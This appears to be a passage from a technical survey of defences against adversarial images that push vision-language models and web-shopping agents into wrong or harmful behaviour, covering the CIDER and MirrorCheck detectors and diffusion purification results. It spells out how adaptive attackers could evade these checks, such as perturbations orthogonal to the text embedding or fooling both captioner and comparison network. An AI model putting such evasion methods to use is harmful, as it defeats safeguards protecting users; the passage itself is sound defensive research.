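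CIDER, a detector from 2024, looks for images that an attacker has altered to make a chat model comply with a harmful request. It denoises the image and compares both versions with the user's text q:

cos(f(x̃), g(q)) − cos(f(x̂), g(q))

Here f and g produce embeddings for images and text. An image optimised to support a harmful request tends to have an embedding closer to that of the request. Denoising removes some of this similarity, and a large drop reveals the attack.

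If all the embeddings have length 1, the formula equals (f(x̃) − f(x̂)) · g(q), so it measures feature changes only in the direction of the text embedding. This should reduce false alarms, because harmless changes from denoising mostly point in other directions. But an attack that moves the features at right angles to the text embedding does not change the score. An attacker who knew about the check would have to control only this one number.

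MirrorCheck, also from 2024, makes its reference from the model's answer. The model captions the observed image, an image generator draws a new picture from the caption, and the detector compares the features of the two pictures. If an attack makes the model describe a cat as a truck, the new picture shows a truck and does not resemble the input.

When an attack succeeds, this reference shows what the attacker wanted the model to recognise, so it can't stand in for the clean sample. The generated picture does, however, contain none of the attack's pixel perturbation. Because a caption leaves out most of a picture's details, even a clean image will produce a new picture with a different background, pose and lighting. The threshold has to allow for these differences, so small changes, such as a different number on a price tag, may go unnoticed.

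The network that compares the two pictures also has to resist the attack. If the perturbation gives the cat a truck's features in that network too, the pictures will seem to match. An adaptive attacker would therefore try to push both the captioning model and the comparison network toward the same wrong object.

### Purifying what an agent sees

Some chat models work as agents that read web pages and act on them. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested diffusion purifiers on an agent that had to choose one of five products on a shop page. The attacker could alter the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, which is visible but leaves the product recognisable. A second task was to answer questions about text in photographs.

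Standard diffusion purifiers shrink the input to 256 by 256 pixels, which made much of the text unreadable and lowered clean accuracy on the second task by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues instead divided the image into overlapping tiles, purified each at full resolution, and took a majority vote over 20 runs. This reduced the loss to 4.0 points.

They then compared their main purifier, a faster version of an existing method, with transformations that need little compute, such as JPEG compression, fewer colour levels and random noise. They set each transformation to the greatest strength that lowered clean accuracy on shop pages by no more than the purifier's 3.0 points. Against perturbations designed to survive the resizing and compression common on websites, the agent chose correctly on 85.0% of pages with the purifier and at most 40.0% with any of these transformations. In a wider test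 on other pages with new products, the figures were 83.2% and 44.0%.

An adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 57.5% with the purifier, 8.3% with JPEG and 12.1% with random noise. The test used only 60 pages, and Lin and colleagues treat 57.5% as an upper bound. A stronger setting kept accuracy at 80.8% but lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points.

Setting the noise level according to the input did not help. SSNI, which adds more noise to images that are less natural according to the diffusion model, kept 56.7% accuracy against attackers who did not know the defence. A fixed noise level with the same clean accuracy kept 75.0%. Many of the perturbations were broad, smooth colour changes, which hardly raised SSNI's estimate.

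The same smooth perturbations would be hard to detect by comparing the page with its purified version, because a median of 91% of their energy remained in the product photo after purification. The agent could instead compare the products it picks on the two versions and raise an alarm if they differ. Lin and colleagues did not try this, but their results on unattacked pages imply a false-alarm rate of at least 3%, because purification makes the agent's choice wrong on at least that share of them.
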